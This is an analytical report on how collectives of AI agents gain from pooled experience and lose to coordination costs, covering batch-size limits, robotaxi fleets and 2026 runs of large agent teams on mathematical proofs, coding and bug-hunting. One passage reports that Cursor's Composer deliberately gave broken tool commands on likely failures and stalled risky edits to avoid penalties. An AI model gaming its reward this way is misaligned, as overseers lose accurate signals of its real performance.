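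Adding learners also saved about as much time as it could have. In one experiment, the number of learners rose from four to 16 for half of the training work, and training took 62 per cent as long, almost exactly the figure expected if the extra learners lost no time to coordination. But 16 is a small number, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. A million instances would not each need to be a learner, though, since they could send their records to a few that were. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) also warns that researchers have mostly checked how well models trained this way predict text, and know less about how they perform after later training.

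### Limits on learning in parallel

A model trains in steps. At each step it processes a batch of examples, which give an estimate of how the weights should change, and then the weights change slightly. A larger batch improves the estimate, but beyond some point, called the critical batch size, extra examples add very little. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) credits McCandlish and colleagues with a model of this trade-off between speed and efficiency. In their 2018 paper, training with a batch of size *B* takes

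*S*(1 + *B*ᶜ/*B*) steps and *E*(1 + *B*/*B*ᶜ) examples,

where *B*ᶜ is the critical batch size, and *S* and *E* are the smallest numbers of steps and examples that could reach the same result.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,001 |

Once a collective reaches the critical batch size, adding instances can at most halve the number of training steps. Training then resembles the serial part of a job in Amdahl's law.

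*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch size is 22.91*D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the total number of training tokens. For a trillion training tokens, that is about 10 million. If each training step took one second, a million instances writing 100 tokens a second would produce 100 million tokens per step, ten times as many as the training could use efficiently.

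This estimate extends the formula well beyond the 152 billion tokens of that paper's largest run. It also applies to ordinary text, and feedback from live use is less consistent, so larger batches may remain useful for longer. Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to make any progress with Composer.

Training on new material can also overwrite a model's older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old examples helps prevent this, but if they make up half of every batch, training on the same amount of new material takes twice as much compute. A human firm may instead lose skills because experienced people leave.

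Pooled experience spreads bad lessons as easily as good ones. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its coding model, Composer, gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to give broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures did not count against it. It also began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing how it scored the model.

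A collective can try each update on a few instances before giving it to the rest. But if a new habit ruins one job in 1,000, a trial of 10,000 jobs would show only about ten extra failures, which would be hard to notice if several hundred jobs failed anyway. After release, the same habit would ruin 1,000 jobs in every million.

### Cars and coding agents

Driverless taxis are a favourable case for pooled experience because cars on separate journeys need little coordination. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver and were adding 50 million a quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) concluded that Waymo's advantage was not shrinking as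 it grew, but that the company still had to prove itself outside its home market.

Growth does not remove every overhead. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. That may depend more on where customers want to go than on fleet size, and an empty car still gathers driving experience.

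Waymo's cars share detailed maps that the company updates continually, so they can use some new knowledge without changing the driving model. But even a fleet this large cannot encounter every rare event. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company also trains and tests its system in simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car. A program checks millions of road miles each week for bad driving, along with tens of billions of simulated ones. A smaller company with a good simulator could also simulate rare events, which reduces the advantage of having the largest fleet.

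Tesla has logged far more miles than Waymo, but a human supervised most of them. Particle.news' *Tesla's FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk's Data Target* reports that the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, so it covered more in two days than Waymo did in a quarter. In July 2026 Tesla announced just over 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton's (2026) *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. By December it had announced 10 million autonomous miles for its taxis, though Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that this might include supervised miles.

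If mileage alone determined skill, and each doubling of mileage cut errors by 20 per cent, 50 times as many miles would give Tesla about 28 per cent of Waymo's error rate. Tesla started unsupervised driving later than Waymo, which suggests that other factors matter a great deal. The two companies use different sensors and software, and a system may learn different things from a mile in which a person prevents a mistake than from a mile in which no one intervenes. The comparison therefore cannot show how much either company gained from a larger fleet.

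Cursor's results are easier to interpret because the company tested versions of Composer against each other on real users. With the updated version, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the edits, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The company also trained Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Cursor reports that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1 per cent, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. These improvements are worthwhile but fall far short of a 20 per cent saving at every doubling.

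### Finding the break-even size

A simple model can compare the gain from shared experience with the cost of coordination. Suppose an instance that works and learns alone produces one unit of output. In a collective of *N*, it gains *g* units for every doubling of distinct experience and loses *c* units for every member of the collective, so it produces

1 + *g* log₂ *D* − *cN*.

*D*, from the earlier formula, is the number of completely different experiences that are worth as much as *N* overlapping ones. The table assumes that each doubling adds 5 per cent to an instance's output. The best size is the one with the highest output per instance. Above the break-even size, each instance would produce more alone.

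| Correlation between experiences | Overhead per member (*c*) | Best size | Gain per instance at best size | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One millionth | 72,000 | 73% | 996,000 |
| 0.001 | One millionth | 8,000 | 48% | 498,000 |
| 0.01 | One millionth | 2,600 | 33% | 332,000 |
| 0.001 | One ten-thousandth | 490 | 37% | 4,800 |
| 0.001 | One hundred-millionth | 84,000 | 50% | 50 million |

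Overlapping experience lowers the best size much more than the break-even size. A collective could therefore grow far beyond its best size and still seem successful, because each member would do better than it could alone. Cutting overhead makes larger collectives worthwhile, but it barely raises the gain per instance once few new lessons remain.

These sizes depend on overhead growing in proportion to membership. If it grew only with the number of management layers, large collectives would do much better. For example, if each doubling of the collective added 1 per cent of a unit to each instance's overhead, and the correlation between experiences were 0.001, the break-even size would be about a quadrillion instances.

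The model also treats learning together and working together as a single choice, but a collective can do one without the other. Waymo's cars do not have to agree on a route, and SkillClaw's agents improve without communicating. A million instances could work in 100,000 separate teams but share one library and one set of weights, and so get most of the learning with little of the overhead. Pooled experience helps less when the whole collective works on one enormous design. The last instance to join adds to everyone's coordination work but probably teaches the others almost nothing new, and there may be few earlier projects of that kind to learn from.

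An operator could estimate *g* and the overlap by training copies of one model on the records of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 randomly chosen instances, then testing them all on new jobs. Equal improvements at each step would mean that the larger groups were still adding distinct experience. Repeating the tests a few months later would show how quickly the lessons went out of date. Measuring *c* requires a different experiment, in which teams of different sizes do the same joint task with the same model, notes and compute per instance. Otherwise a larger team's extra knowledge or compute could hide its coordination costs.

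## What happened when AI teams were made larger?

During 2026, AI companies put teams of dozens, hundreds and eventually thousands of agents to work on single projects. Most of these runs were demonstrations meant to solve a problem. The engineers changed the model, tools and task along with the number of agents, so their results don't measure coordination overhead. The engineers did report what went wrong as teams grew and how they fixed it, and a few smaller studies varied team size on purpose.

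### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Agents running an internal model found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

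OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance and had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once.

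A group of 10,000 contains about 50 million possible pairs. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, so even if every message had linked a different pair, only about one pair in 19 would have been in contact. The agents also produced about 130 billion output tokens. If all the messages and tokens came from the successful group, its average member sent about three messages an hour and produced about 48,000 output tokens per message sent. If other groups sent some of the messages, the successful group's message rate was lower.

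However, a single message can have many readers, and OpenAI did not report how many agents read each one. If the messages averaged 200 tokens, together they would have filled 540 context windows of a million tokens each. No agent could have held more than a small part of the discussion in context, so the group must have worked without most of Brooks's channels.

The run was expensive, but a large company could afford it. OpenAI's executives said it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 for each of 10,000 agents.

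The effect of the team's size is hard to separate from other factors. A much smaller team of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a more fully trained version of the model partway through. Outside information may also have helped. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster claims that OpenAI sent a prompt after hearing about his team's work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

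The Navier–Stokes group may have used up to 176 times as many agent-hours as the Euler team, but its problem was harder, so the ratio doesn't measure coordination losses. A useful comparison would have needed a second group of perhaps 1,000 agents with the same model, prompts and starting material. Without one, the run shows that 10,000 agents can solve a problem together, but not whether the last 9,000 made much difference.

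### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Two teams of different sizes at Anthropic each worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but mathematicians expected it to take years to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized it in 11 days in August 2026.

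Their first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that hosts the project, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Only about 7 per cent of the substantive lines in the final proof came from these attempts.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built around a shared graph of everything that remained to be proved. An agent posted each statement as a "card", linked to the statements it depended on. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. An agent could then prove the statement or split it into smaller ones, and any agent looking for work could search the graph for cards that were ready.

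Prove2Me also kept each statement in a separate file from its proof. An agent could use another agent's theorem by reading only the statement, not a proof that might be thousands of lines long. This is Parnas's principle of hiding information behind an interface, and it works especially well in mathematics because Lean checks that the hidden proof establishes the statement.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce the finished proof, which contains about 29,500 theorems. That is roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, or a fifth of a one-million-token context window. The graph therefore split a project thousands of times too large for one agent into pieces that an agent could handle alone.

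Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, shows how the agents used these shared records. On the fourth day, one agent checked another agent's estimate that a lemma would take a few days, and realized that the lemma's proof relied on a theorem that was expected to take months. On the fifth day, three agents noticed within 25 seconds of one another that the platform had marked a major result as proved. That morning, their shared plan had allowed one to three weeks for the rest of that part of the argument.

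The switch to Prove2Me is good evidence that poor records had held the team back, though the platform also sped up compilation and made existing theorems easier to search for. It helped very small teams too. Anthropic used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize another result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days, and the agents collaborated entirely through the platform.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) described a much larger team that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem again. One lead agent split up the work and assigned it to 999 helpers. Instead of Prove2Me, they used Git, a standard system for combining code changes, and a shared database where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work.

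| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines in the proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mathematical direction from people | Occasional priorities | None during the run |

The second team was about nine times as fast and used a third of the tokens. Team size was not the only difference, however, so the comparison does not show that larger teams are more efficient. The second team used a newer model, which may have needed fewer attempts at each step. It also started with 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, the definitions it would need, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and a list of 60 statements to prove, with 59 intermediate results leading to the theorem itself.

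The milestones probably mattered most. Deciding how to divide a project is hard to do in parallel, and the first team had to find its own intermediate goals as it worked. The second team had a list of them and could start on many at once. A thousand agents might have taken much longer to start without that list. A team of ten might also have used fewer tokens than the first team if it had been given the list.

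The token counts also suggest that the thousand agents were not all busy. Each wrote about 19 tokens a second on average, compared with about 126 in the first team, if that team had 50 agents. The larger team's agents may have spent more time reading, waiting for Lean to check their work or waiting for something to do. A team can finish much sooner even if many of its members are underused, and since idle agents write no tokens, the token count does not show how much capacity went unused.

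Computer hardware was another obstacle to growth. When Martin and his colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine. The problem resembles the queue for a shared resource in Gunther's law and was unrelated to how well the agents worked together.

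### Programmers who rarely talk

Cursor, the maker of the coding model Composer, was already running hundreds of agents in January 2026. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), Cursor first had the agents coordinate as equals. They got stuck waiting for locks, which let only one agent at a time change something they all share. They also became risk-averse. In a team without a leader, an agent can avoid conflicts by picking a small, safe task, but this leaves the difficult parts to others.

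Cursor replaced this arrangement with planners, workers and a judge. Planners created tasks. Each worker finished its task and submitted the changes without consulting other workers or taking the whole project into account. At the end of each cycle, the judge decided whether to continue, and any new cycle started fresh. With this arrangement, hundreds of workers could submit changes to the same branch of the code with few conflicts.

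The agents wrote a web browser in close to a week, with more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Another team spent three weeks moving existing software to a different framework, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers were mostly satisfied that the agents could work for days without drifting from their task. But line counts don't measure quality, and a large team may write more lines than it needs. The second Fermat team's proof, for example, was a seventh as long as the first team's proof of the same theorem.

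Anthropic's computer game experiment, in which naming a chief executive made little difference, is better evidence about the effect of size because it gave the same job to groups of 10 to 80 agents. Each group had 12 hours to write an open-world fantasy game. The agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a code repository. They submitted changes to the code as pull requests, which became part of the game only when someone merged them.

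Agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew, and the drop was steep for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, those models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most of them unmerged. Anthropic found that the changes often conflicted and that agents then abandoned them. A group of 80 has eight times as many agents as a group of 10 but about 70 times as many pairs, so a small chance of conflict between any two agents can become a serious problem.

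Newer models merged most of their pull requests even in large groups. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview managed this mainly by avoiding one another's code. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, and the typical agent running either model wrote nearly all of the code in its files itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

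Avoiding shared files can be a sensible way to divide a program, as Parnas argued, if the parts fit together. It is unclear whether they did here. All the groups produced bad games that had baffling interfaces and did not run at human speed, but Anthropic partly blamed the models' poor taste in games. A merged change could still make the game worse. Larger groups used more compute in total without producing a good game.

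The differences between models are more informative than the games. With the same task and number of agents, a newer model could produce a working process where an older one left abandoned changes. Some coordination costs therefore depend on ability and may fall as models improve, even if the number of possible conflicts still grows with the square of team size.

### Searching together or apart

Searching needs less coordination than writing a program, because one agent's mistake rarely spoils another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents received the same prompt and could talk on a forum, choose where to look and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents, each assigned to one section of the code.

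| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Output tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Swarm | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |

Within the core code, the swarm and the independent agents used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside that code, where Anthropic had not let the independent agents search. Much of the swarm's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find, which independent agents could have had too.

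Cooperation still had some benefits. The swarm's agents built tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a developer would gain from using both. The model made a bigger difference than the method, as a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws. Anthropic expects specialized, coordinated swarms to beat independent searches in future, but this experiment used only one size of swarm, so it cannot show whether 450 agents would find ten times as many flaws.

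Copies are less suited to a search if they all tend to look in the same place. When Anthropic asked another swarm to create something impressive, with each agent working on its own project, more than half of the agents chose either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. OpenAI gave its groups opposite versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, which guarded against this kind of duplication.

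### How many independent agents is a team worth?

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured duplication in teams of up to 30 agents. They named the effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that people pulling together each pulled less hard as the group grew. AI agents do not get tired or lazy, but extra agents add little if they give the same answers. The formula for overlapping experience also gives the number of independent agents that a team is worth, if *ρ* now stands for the correlation between the agents' answers. They allowed this correlation to change with team size, setting *ρ* = *cN*^(−β) for a team of *N* agents. If β is zero, the correlation is the same at any team size, and no team can be worth more than 1/*c* independent agents. If β is between zero and one, a team's worth keeps growing,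 but more slowly than its size.

Each agent answered a question alone and could then revise its answer twice. In the debating teams, agents saw the answers of all the other agents in their team before revising. For these teams β was close to zero, so their worth had a ceiling. The table shows the ceilings for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a version of it more than four times as large, and a mixture of three small models from different developers.

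| Questions | Small model | Larger model | Three small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Number problems | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Debate removed much of the variety among agents. On the number problems, 30 copies were worth about six independent agents when each revised its answer without seeing the others', but 1.8 when they debated. Mixing models raised the ceiling for debating teams on all three kinds of question, but every mixed team was worth fewer than three independent agents, so on the number problems mixing helped less than dropping the debate.

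These numbers measure the variety of answers, not their accuracy. A team whose agents all give the right answer counts as only one independent agent, which partly explains the low values for the larger model. Accuracy on the number problems rose from about 10 per cent for one attempt to between 26 and 28 per cent. Agents that only reconsidered their own answers gained slightly more than agents that debated, so most of the benefit evidently came from reconsidering. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens for each independent agent the team was equivalent to.

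A developer can estimate *c* and β from small teams. Values fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12 per cent. Extending the formula to much larger teams is riskier, but it gives a rough idea of how much duplication could matter. With the values for copies that revised alone on the number problems, 10,000 agents would be worth about 30.

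OpenAI's team was presumably worth far more than that, because its members did not all answer the same question. Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly tested small open models on short questions, with every agent doing the whole task. Their result applies best to the part of a project where many copies propose an approach or vote on one, and it is weak evidence about agents that prove different lemmas.

### Why eight is not the best team size

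Wu and colleagues tested teams of one to 32 agents on eight applications. Teams used the fewest tokens per agent at six agents for a cinema booking system and at about eight for the other seven applications. This doesn't establish the best team size, because dividing total tokens by the number of agents doesn't measure how much work a team gets done per token.

Suppose, for example, that an application needs 64,000 tokens of planning, each agent adds 2,000 tokens, and keeping a team of *n* agents informed takes 1,000*n*² tokens.

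| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| 8 | 144,000 | 18,000 |
| 32 | 1,152,000 | 36,000 |

A team of eight agents uses the fewest tokens per agent, but its total is more than twice what one agent uses to build the same application. Tokens per agent fall at first only because the planning is shared among more agents, and they would fall in the same way if the extra agents contributed nothing. A measure of productivity would divide output, such as working features, by total tokens, and would also include how long the team took.

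Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their token counts combine coordination with other work, so they could not measure coordination separately. They measured quality in a separate comparison of ways to organize a team. Their own design, based on Brooks's idea of a surgical team with specialized roles, completed 84 per cent of the required functions, compared with 51 per cent for an older system, MetaGPT. It made a third fewer calls to agents than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens. It did only slightly better than Claude Code, which represented a single coding agent, and took a third longer. The comparison used small applications and did not vary the number of agents.

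### What the failures lacked

The successful projects had checkable results, work that could be divided, and records that kept the agents informed. Teams that had only two of these show why all three matter. The first Fermat teams could check every step with Lean, and the later success showed that the proof could be divided, but without a good shared record the agents lost track of the work. Anthropic's game builders had a forum and a shared store of code, and they could work on separate files, but they had no test of whether the game was any good. Carlini gave his 16 agents tests and shared notes, but they were no faster than one agent at compiling the Linux kernel until he found a way to divide the task.

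The same pattern appears in smaller experiments. Kim and colleagues found that teams did worst on sequential planning tasks. Agents in the hidden-profile experiment failed to put what they knew into a common record, and in another case, agents with no shared queue flooded a system with job requests. None of these cases proves that the three conditions are enough, and companies have more reason to publish a team's successes than its failures. More than half of the tokens in OpenAI's effort went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the company's announcement reports a solution to only one of those other problems.

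The largest team had only a hundredth of the million members considered in the theory. A team of a million would have about 10,000 times as many possible pairs, and if it consisted of groups as large as OpenAI's, somebody would have to combine the insights of 100 groups. That might be feasible for a well-divided proof, since most agents would need only a few statements from the rest. It would be much harder for a military campaign or a negotiation, because no program can certify a plan in advance and a change to one part can undo another. In these runs, the decision closest to open-ended strategy was to take agents off other problems and concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's researchers made it themselves.
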